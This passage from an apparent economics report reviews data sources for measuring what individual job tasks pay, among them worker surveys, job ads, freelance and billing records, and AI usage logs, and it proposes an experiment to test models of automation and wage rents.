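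Autor and Handel's survey gives a stronger reason to collect task data from individuals. A worker's own answers still helped predict pay after controlling for the occupation's O\*NET scores and the average answers of other respondents in it. The two occupational measures did not always agree. Occupations with higher manual scores in O\*NET paid slightly more, other scores being equal, while those with higher manual scores in the survey paid less.

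### German and international surveys

Germany has collected task data from individual workers for much longer, through surveys that the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) and its partners have run since 1979. The 2024 survey was the eighth (Lück, Hünefeld and Siefer, *The most important facts and questions about the 2024 BIBB/BAuA Employment Survey*). The surveys cover general activities, not the specific tasks of each occupation, and do not record the hours each activity takes. Each survey also has different respondents.

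The German results resemble the American ones. Rohrbach-Schmidt's *Putting tasks to the test* used the survey from 2011 and 2012 and found that occupation determined much of what people did. It also found that tasks varied within occupations with workers' education and workplace characteristics, and that these differences predicted wages.

Comparisons over time are harder because the questions changed between surveys. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013) sorted the questions from the first five surveys into types of task in several ways, and the choice of sorting affected their conclusions about how work in Germany had changed. A finding that an occupation has become less routine may therefore depend on which questions a researcher counts as measuring routine work.

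With that caution, the surveys can help explain why workers in similar occupations fare differently. *The Role of Within-Occupation Task Changes in Wage Development* (2022) combines them with 25 years of administrative records on individual employment. Workers in occupations that began and stayed routine had substantial wage penalties, while wages held steady or rose in occupations that became less routine. Changes in who worked in these occupations did not explain the difference. The finding supports the idea that tasks matter for pay, but the paper compares whole occupations over time and does not show which workers in them gained or lost particular tasks.

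More recent German surveys also cover AI. *Working with artificial intelligence, but smartly* (2025) reports from the 2024 BIBB survey that people use AI mainly for analytical and nonroutine tasks. BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute, published results from a separate 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees that asked about AI and changes in job tasks. That survey questioned employees at only one point in time, so its data on task changes depend on their memory.

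The largest international source is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which records what people do at work, how often they do it and what they earn. *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries* (Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella, 2020) used it to extend Autor and Handel's analysis to 20 countries.

In *Task-Biased Technology Adoption Across Countries*, Carlini and Cesana (2025) used the same survey to estimate task shares for 149,494 workers in 35 countries. They scored each worker from 0 to 1 on cognitive, interactive and routine work, then divided each score by the sum of the three. They found that differences within occupations accounted for more than half of the differences between countries in the share of routine work.

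The share of time assigned to each type of work depends on how frequency is converted into time. Someone who scores 1 on all three types gets a share of one-third for each, as does someone who scores 0.2 on all three. Someone who scores 0.5 on routine work and zero on the others gets a routine share of 100%. The routine score mostly measures a lack of freedom to decide how and when to work. A nurse on a fixed schedule might score high on it even if every patient presents a different problem.

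An employer can affect both a worker's tasks and pay. Using data from 46 countries, De Vera and Garcia-Brazales (2024) found in *Establishment Size and the Task Content of Jobs* that people in larger establishments do more nonroutine analytical work, even within narrow occupations. They also earn 15% more before any adjustments. If large employers pay everyone more, researchers comparing clerks could mistake this premium for a reward for analytical work. To separate the two, they need a survey that identifies each worker's employer as well as the worker's tasks.

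### Recording time and following workers

*Job Tasks, Time Allocation, and Wages* (Stinebrickner, Stinebrickner and Sullivan, 2019) comes closer to measuring actual task shares. The researchers used a panel of graduates of Berea College in Kentucky that recorded how much time each person spent working with people, information and objects at different skill levels. It was the first data set to follow individual workers over time with task information for each of their jobs. They found that current tasks matter considerably for wages and that high-skilled tasks pay much more than low-skilled ones.

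Records that follow the same worker over time can show what each task pays, which a single year's data on that worker cannot. Suppose a clerk earns $24 an hour while spending 40% of the week matching invoices and 60% reconciling accounts. A year later, matching takes 20% of the week and the wage is $26. If neither task's pay has changed, matching must pay $18 an hour and reconciling $28.

But the solution is wrong if the employer raised everyone's pay by $2 regardless of how the clerk divided their time. The panel also comes from one small college, groups tasks into broad categories and records one wage for each job, so it can show how pay varies with the use of time, but not what any one person earns for an hour of a particular task.

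The main US household survey also follows people for short periods. Ahn and Carollo used its data and found an increase in activity changes among workers exposed to AI. The survey records whether people's activities changed while they stayed in the same job, but not how much time they spent on each activity before or after. Ahn and Carollo also had to assign AI exposure by occupation.

### Task differences and wage dispersion

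With WageIndicator, a volunteer web survey, researchers can compare task differences and wage dispersion more directly. Respondents see between 4 and 14 tasks specific to their occupation and report whether they do each one daily, weekly, monthly, yearly or never. Dutch responses from 2013 and 2014 cover 5,230 people and 745 tasks in the 100 most common occupations.

After adjustments for education, experience, industry and other characteristics, the gap between typical and lowest wages was larger in occupations whose workers differed more in how often they did each task. These task differences explained 5% to 7% of the variation in the gap across occupations. They were not clearly related to the Gini index, which measures inequality across the whole range of wages.

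Whether these data show a link therefore depends on the measure. I would give the positive result little weight. With an average of about 52 respondents per occupation, the lowest wage may depend on one or two people. The gap is also more sensitive than the Gini index to differences among high wages, and better-paid occupations had more varied tasks, so part of the link may reflect the level of pay.

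Even a strong link would not show that automation changes dispersion, because the comparison is between occupations at a single point in time. The survey also over-represents young, highly educated and male respondents.

### Job advertisements

Advertisements describe individual jobs and go back much further than most task surveys. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, analyzed about 4.2 million job ads from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They used software to match job titles to occupations and counted words associated with different types of task.

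Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, words for routine mental tasks fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand, and words for interactive tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83. Changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as the movement of workers between occupations did.

Estimates of what drives inequality depend heavily on whether tasks can change within an occupation. From 1960 to 2000, the logarithm of the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of men's earnings grew by 0.42. Atalay and colleagues attributed 0.23 of the 0.42 to shifts in the mix of tasks when they let each occupation's tasks change over time, but only 0.04 when they held those tasks fixed. Changes in the implied prices of tasks slightly reduced the gap.

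This is good evidence that an occupation's tasks change over time, but it doesn't show how wages vary within an occupation, because the earnings gap is measured across all men. The researchers also linked the ads to earnings using average task content for each occupation and year, which removes any differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation.

A job ad reports what an employer chose to mention when hiring. It might mention typing once for a job that involves typing all day. Employers may also have started to write more about teamwork and communication without changing the work. Unlike surveys, ads don't depend on what workers remember.

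The job titles in job ads may be more informative than official occupations. Atalay and colleagues cite research on online postings that found large differences in required skills and advertised salaries within narrow occupations, with job titles explaining much of the variation. An occupation may therefore contain several kinds of job that employers already distinguish and pay differently.

### Prices for pieces of work

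Some markets price individual pieces of work instead of whole jobs. Freelancers on online platforms often quote a price per project. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays doctors a set fee for each procedure. Many law firms record lawyers' time in six-minute units, with a description of each activity.

A freelance price is close to task pay because it covers a specific piece of work by a specific person. To convert it into an hourly rate, a researcher needs to subtract costs and count unpaid time:

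hourly pay = (price − platform fee − expenses) / (time on the project + unpaid time)

Suppose a translator charges $200 for a report, pays the platform 10% and spends $10 on software. The translation takes five hours, and finding the client and making revisions take another two. The price works out to $40 per hour of translating, but after expenses the translator earns about $24 per hour worked.

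Now suppose AI cuts the translation time to two hours and competition lowers the price to $130, while the other time and costs stay the same. The price of the project falls by 35%, but the translator's hourly pay rises by 10%, to about $27. A researcher who treated the price as task pay would wrongly conclude that pay had fallen. The translator could still earn less overall if there were too few projects to fill the week.

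A freelance project can also combine several tasks, such as translating, formatting and dealing with the client. Freelancers can specialize in projects that employees would have to combine with other work, so freelance prices may differ from what an hour of the same work is worth within a job.

Medical fees have a different limitation. Medicare sets them using estimates of the doctor's work, practice costs and malpractice insurance costs. The fee may go to a hospital or practice that pays the doctor a salary. Even if the doctor receives the part meant for their work, the fee does not depend on how quickly they work.

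If two surgeons each receive $300 for the same procedure, and one needs an hour while the other needs 90 minutes, they earn $300 and $200 an hour. If a new instrument lets both finish in 40 minutes, both earn $450 an hour. The dispersion in hourly pay within the task disappears, but the fee records show $300 both before and after. Detecting the change would require records of each surgeon's time as well as the fee.

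Legal time records can show how many hours each lawyer spent reviewing documents, drafting contracts or negotiating, so they can provide the task shares that most surveys lack. But firms usually set one billing rate for each lawyer, so an associate who bills $300 an hour for document review would bill the same for negotiation.

That $300 is also what the client pays the firm, not what the associate earns. The firm uses part of it for offices, support staff and partners' profits, and may write off hours the client considers excessive. If software takes over document review, the records could show the associate's hours moving to other work, but a researcher would also need the firm's payroll to see any change in pay.

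### Logs of AI use

AI companies have records of which tasks people use their systems for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks, and OpenAI has published similar analyses of how people use ChatGPT. These logs record actual use rather than expert judgments about what AI could do.

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, used Anthropic's data on 19,530 tasks. One task, modifying existing software to correct errors or improve performance, accounted for 2.68% of all requests. The researchers added up the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to frequent ones, and attached wages from a government household survey.

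Wages were slightly higher in occupations with more AI use. They tended to be lower where people delegated work to Claude and higher where they worked with it. The logs contain no wages, so these results describe occupations rather than individual workers. They do not show that using AI changed anyone's pay, and well-paid occupations may involve more work that suits a chatbot.

A share of conversations also doesn't measure a share of working time. Suppose 100,000 tutors each send Claude one request a week and 10,000 actuaries each send five. The tutors send twice as many requests in total, although the average actuary uses Claude five times as often. Neither number measures how many hours AI saved or how long people spent checking its answers.

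We also can't tell from the matched O\*NET task who made the request. A request to fix code could come from a programmer, a biologist or a student. Postsecondary teaching accounts for 20% of requests in Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's data, spread over 37 kinds of teacher. Some of these requests may come from students whose coursework resembles the tasks that O\*NET lists for their teachers.

AI usage logs are most useful for detecting which tasks people have started to do with AI, sooner than most surveys could. To connect this use to pay, a researcher would need to know the user's job and wage, and the time spent on the task with and without AI.

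None of the sources above records time, output and pay for every task that a worker does.

| Source | What counts as a task | Time on each task | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Handel's survey | Broad types of activity | Rough shares for some | No | Wage for the whole job |
| BIBB surveys | General activities | No | No | Wage for the whole job |
| OECD adult skills survey | General activities | Frequency only | No | Earnings for the whole job |
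| Berea panel | Work with people, information or objects | Yes | No | Wage for the whole job |
| WageIndicator | Tasks specific to an occupation | Frequency only | No | Wage for the whole job |
| Newspaper job ads | Words in the ad | No | No | Added from other data |
| Freelance contracts | Projects | Sometimes | Finished project | Price before costs |
| Medicare fees | Procedures | No | Completed procedure | Set fee, not the doctor's pay |
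| Legal time records | Described activities | Yes | No | Client's rate, not the lawyer's pay |
| AI usage logs | Requests matched to tasks | No | No | No |

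## The data and the test that a task-level model needs

A proper test would need at least six items of data on the same workers, but existing sources record these items separately.

| Data | Prediction that is untestable without it |
|---|---|
| The same workers over time | Losing a task changes a worker's pay (a change in average pay could come from people joining and leaving) |
| Each worker's hours on each task | Automation has a larger effect on workers who spent more time on the automated task |
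| Output or quality on each task | Workers who were unusually good at the automated task fall behind colleagues, and freed time improves the remaining tasks |
| Pay, including bonuses, and total hours | Any prediction about hourly wages |
| The date a machine took over each task, for each worker | Pay changes after automation, not before it |
| Where displaced workers go and what they earn there | Displaced workers lose a rent |

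Average hours for an occupation cannot replace each worker's own hours. Suppose one clerk settles six disputes a day at 20 minutes each, and another settles two at an hour each. Both spend two hours on disputes. But the two clerks' average number of disputes is four, their average duration is 40 minutes, and multiplying these averages gives two hours and 40 minutes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* acknowledges that its method has this problem and that the individual records needed to solve it do not exist on the scale of O\*NET.

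The date also has to come from each worker, because people may not start using a tool on the day their company buys it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a Census Bureau survey of businesses, found that workers sometimes use AI in their tasks when their firm has not formally adopted it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it in their tasks. Colleagues also differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do so.

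To test the rent model's claim that firms automate high-rent tasks first, researchers need a seventh item, data on which tasks firms could have automated but did not, and what the machines would have cost. Without these data, researchers can't rule out that a firm automated its best-paid task because it had no machine for the others.

### Recovering task pay

Even with all these data, payroll records show only one wage per worker, so researchers would have to infer task pay by comparing the wages of people who divide their time differently. Suppose one worker spends 75% of the week on task A and 25% on task B and earns $50 an hour. Another has the opposite split and earns $30. If both workers earn the same rate for a given task, A must pay $60 an hour and B $20, as in the earlier example of two occupations with these splits.

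This method fails if one worker is better paid at both tasks. Suppose the first worker earns $60 for A and $40 for B, and the second earns $40 and $20. Their wages are then $55 and $25, and the method implies that A pays $70 and B pays $10. The true difference between the tasks is $20 for both workers, but the method gives $60 because it counts the first worker's higher pay at both tasks as a reward for doing more of A. This error is probably common, because employers tend to give the better-paid tasks to more capable people.

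Following the first worker over time avoids the error. If that worker's split reverses, the wage falls from $55 to $45. Moving half the week from A to B lowers the wage by $10 an hour, so A must pay $20 an hour more than B, which gives $60 for A and $40 for B. If the difference is also $20 for the second worker, the wage of $25 implies $40 for A and $20 for B, which is correct.

More generally, if the difference in pay between the tasks is the same amount g for everyone, a worker's wage is

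w = h + g·s

where h is what that worker earns for B and s is the share of time on A. When s changes, the wage changes by g times the change in s, and h drops out. If g varies between workers, the estimate is an average for the people whose tasks changed, who may not be typical. With more tasks, each worker also needs more splits. Working out one clerk's pay for 28 tasks would take 28 different splits, or more than two years of monthly records in which pay for every task stayed the same. In practice researchers would have to group tasks into a few categories.

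The method also requires pay to respond when tasks change. If the employer still pays the first worker $55 after the split reverses, the method implies that both tasks pay $55. The most informative task changes happen for reasons unrelated to the worker, such as a colleague going on leave, but employers rarely adjust pay for those. They do adjust pay for promotions, but a promotion usually also reflects how good the worker is. The most promising data would come from employers that pay partly by output, because a temporary change in tasks can affect earnings there.

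### A feasible design

Suppose a bookkeeping company has many offices, pays bonuses for output and plans to buy software that can do several clerical tasks. For a year beforehand, researchers collect payroll records and each clerk's hours and output by task. Managers rotate some clerks between tasks that year so that researchers can make a first estimate of what each task pays. They need this estimate from before the software arrives, because the software may change what the remaining tasks pay.

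A lottery then decides when each office gets the software. A quarter of the offices start at once and another quarter start every six months. Researchers compare offices that have the software with those still waiting. They should not compare later offices with early ones, because pay in the early offices may still be adjusting. The last offices get the software after 18 months, which leaves none still waiting, so researchers would not detect slower changes in pay.

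The lottery should decide only the date of automation, because if researchers also chose which tasks to automate, they could not test whether firms choose high-rent tasks. But if every office chooses its own tasks, the effect of losing a particular task is harder to isolate, because offices may pick tasks that were already in decline. A compromise is to let most offices choose and to limit the rest to one task picked at random.

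The company's payroll has no information on people after they leave. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that nearly all US employers report each worker's earnings to a state agency every quarter. Researchers could use these records to find leavers' new employers and earnings, but most states do not require employers to report occupation or hours. If a clerk's quarterly earnings fall from $12,480 to $9,360, the clerk's hourly wage may have fallen from $24 to $18, or their weekly hours from 40 to 30. Researchers would therefore also need to survey the leavers.

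The sample would have to be large. Suppose clerks' annual pay changes have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level. If every clerk's pay moved independently, they would need about 390 clerks with the software and 390 without it. With 20 clerks per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' pay changes, they would need about 765 in each group, or almost 80 offices in total. If the software displaced 5% of the clerks who got it, only 38 people would be available to test for lost rents. Several employers would probably have to take part.

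### Predictions that could fail

The rent model and the bundled models make different predictions about this experiment.

| Model | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Among otherwise similar tasks, offices automate those with the highest rents, and displaced clerks earn less elsewhere | Offices choose tasks regardless of rents, or displaced clerks soon earn as much as before |
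| Autor and Thompson | Pay rises if the software takes over easier tasks and falls if it takes over the hardest one | Pay moves in the opposite direction |
| Freund and Mann | Clerks who were better at the automated task than at the rest of the job lose relative to colleagues | Changes in pay are unrelated to earlier differences in skill |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Clerks spend the freed time on the remaining tasks and do them better | Clerks spend more time on those tasks but do them no better |

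Some of these predictions can be true at once, since a clerk could lose both a rent and the benefit of an unusual skill. The wages clerks earn after they leave could help separate the two losses. Suppose a company's payroll shows two clerks each earning $26 an hour for matching invoices, when the usual rate elsewhere is $20. One is no faster than clerks at other companies, and the other is 30% faster. After the software takes over, both find jobs at companies that still match invoices by hand. If the first clerk now earns $20 and the second still earns $26, the extra $6 was a rent for the first and pay for skill for the second.

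Evidence that the company automates too much would not be enough to show that its workers earn rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that employers with the power to set wages have a similar incentive to automate, because hiring one more worker means paying the existing ones more. They also note that their results do not hold if workers and firms bargain efficiently over employment as well as pay. If clerks with high rents kept their tasks by accepting lower pay, that would count against the model's assumption that rents do not fully adjust.

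The experiment would miss part of the effect on wages. In the rent model, automation lowers the base wage of everyone in the affected group, including people whose employers have not automated. Suppose the base wage in a town falls from $20 to $19. A displaced clerk who earned $26 now earns $19, a loss of $7. A clerk doing the same task in an office still waiting to automate keeps the 30% markup and earns $24.70, a loss of $1.30. Comparing the two clerks gives an effect of $5.70, the lost rent at the new base wage, but leaves out the $1.30 that both lost.

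The same problem makes this a weak test of Autor and Thompson's model, in which pay depends on how many people qualify for an occupation. One company's software hardly changes that number. A better test would introduce the tool across whole regions at different times and include the starting pay of new hires.

These data would make wage dispersion a useful check. Researchers could use each clerk's task shares and skills to calculate the dispersion that a model implies for these clerks, then compare it with the dispersion in the payroll. They could also check the assumption in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* that workers' time on each task is fixed. Benzell and Myers expect that letting workers shift their time would change the points at which inequality starts to rise or fall, but not the overall pattern.

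### Practical obstacles

A new tool often changes the task. Suppose a clerk used to spend 16 hours a week matching invoices and now spends four hours checking matches made by software. The software has made the clerk faster at an existing task if checking counts as matching, but it has automated that task if checking counts as a new one. Researchers could fix the list of tasks in advance, record new activities separately and report the results under both definitions.

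Errors in reported hours matter more when researchers study changes, because real changes are often small. Suppose the true changes in clerks' time on a task and the errors in the reported changes each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the two are unrelated, an analysis would estimate a true pay difference of $20 between tasks as $10. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* excluded 34 of its 86 participants because they failed checks of attention, consistency or comprehension, although they only had to judge which tasks take longer. The participants were paid online volunteers, so employees keeping records at work might do better. Software logs do not rely on memory, but they miss phone calls and conversations.

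Detailed logs also raise privacy concerns. A manager could use them to discipline slow clerks, and clerks who expect this may record their time differently. An outside research body could hold the data and keep individual records from the employer. Publishing only totals would protect workers better, but researchers could not then follow anyone from one job to the next.

Employers do not introduce tools at random. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that firms may adopt AI while they are expanding, restructuring or changing their business model. Assigning a tool by lottery solves this problem within a company, but it does not determine which companies take part, and those planning layoffs seem least likely to invite researchers in.

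The hardest obstacle is that employers often set wages by job rather than by task. If a company pays by grade, a clerk's wage may stay the same for years after the work changes. An experiment that found no change in pay would then be hard to interpret, because the tasks may never have had separate rates of pay, or the effect may come later, through promotions, starting pay or layoffs. Researchers should decide before the experiment how long to wait for an effect. If pay has not changed by then, the model would at least be poor at predicting wages over that period.

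### New data collection in 2025 and 2026

Government agencies and researchers have started or proposed several surveys, mostly about who uses AI and for what. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) plans to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe a full day. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the questions will run for two years from January 2027, although in July the bureau was still seeking approval from the White House budget office. This would be the first federal survey to link AI use to a detailed record of people's activities. But *Estimating time spent on work tasks* notes that the survey's categories are too broad to measure time on individual work tasks.

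Other surveys already ask about tasks. In March 2026, about 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Among those who had used it in the previous week, 31% said it saved them one to two hours. This question about time saved covers all their work, so the answers do not show which task became faster. Bick and colleagues' survey links AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* draws on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 workers about tasks from O\*NET.

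Two proposals from the Foundation for American Innovation would help researchers follow workers. The first is to add AI questions to a new federal panel of young people that begins in 2027. One question asks whether AI has changed the type of tasks a person does, but the only possible answers are yes, no and don't know. Researchers would also learn little from the panel about workers in mid-career. The second proposal is to add occupation and hours to the quarterly wage records. This would be more useful for testing task models because it would make it much easier to see where displaced workers go and whether their hourly pay falls.

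Congress is considering related bills. The Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, from December 2025, would set up a pilot project to track moves between occupations, covering at least 15 of them, and would ask for views on giving researchers secure access to individual records. At a hearing on the bill, described in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili recommended linking business surveys to hiring and wages so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with those that do not.

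Companies may also supply more data. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are among the firms that have agreed to share data with the Labor Department. A separate bill, which Senator Warner's office summarizes in *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), would let companies volunteer data on AI use by task. These data could help show when AI spread to a task, but they would be aggregated, so they could not be linked to anyone's pay.

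None of these plans would record hours, output and pay by task for the same workers. Money is also a constraint, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget request for 2027 is about $668 million, almost 6% less than its 2026 budget of $708.5 million. A test like the one above is therefore more likely to come from researchers working with a few employers than from a national survey, although it would still need government wage records to follow workers who leave those employers.
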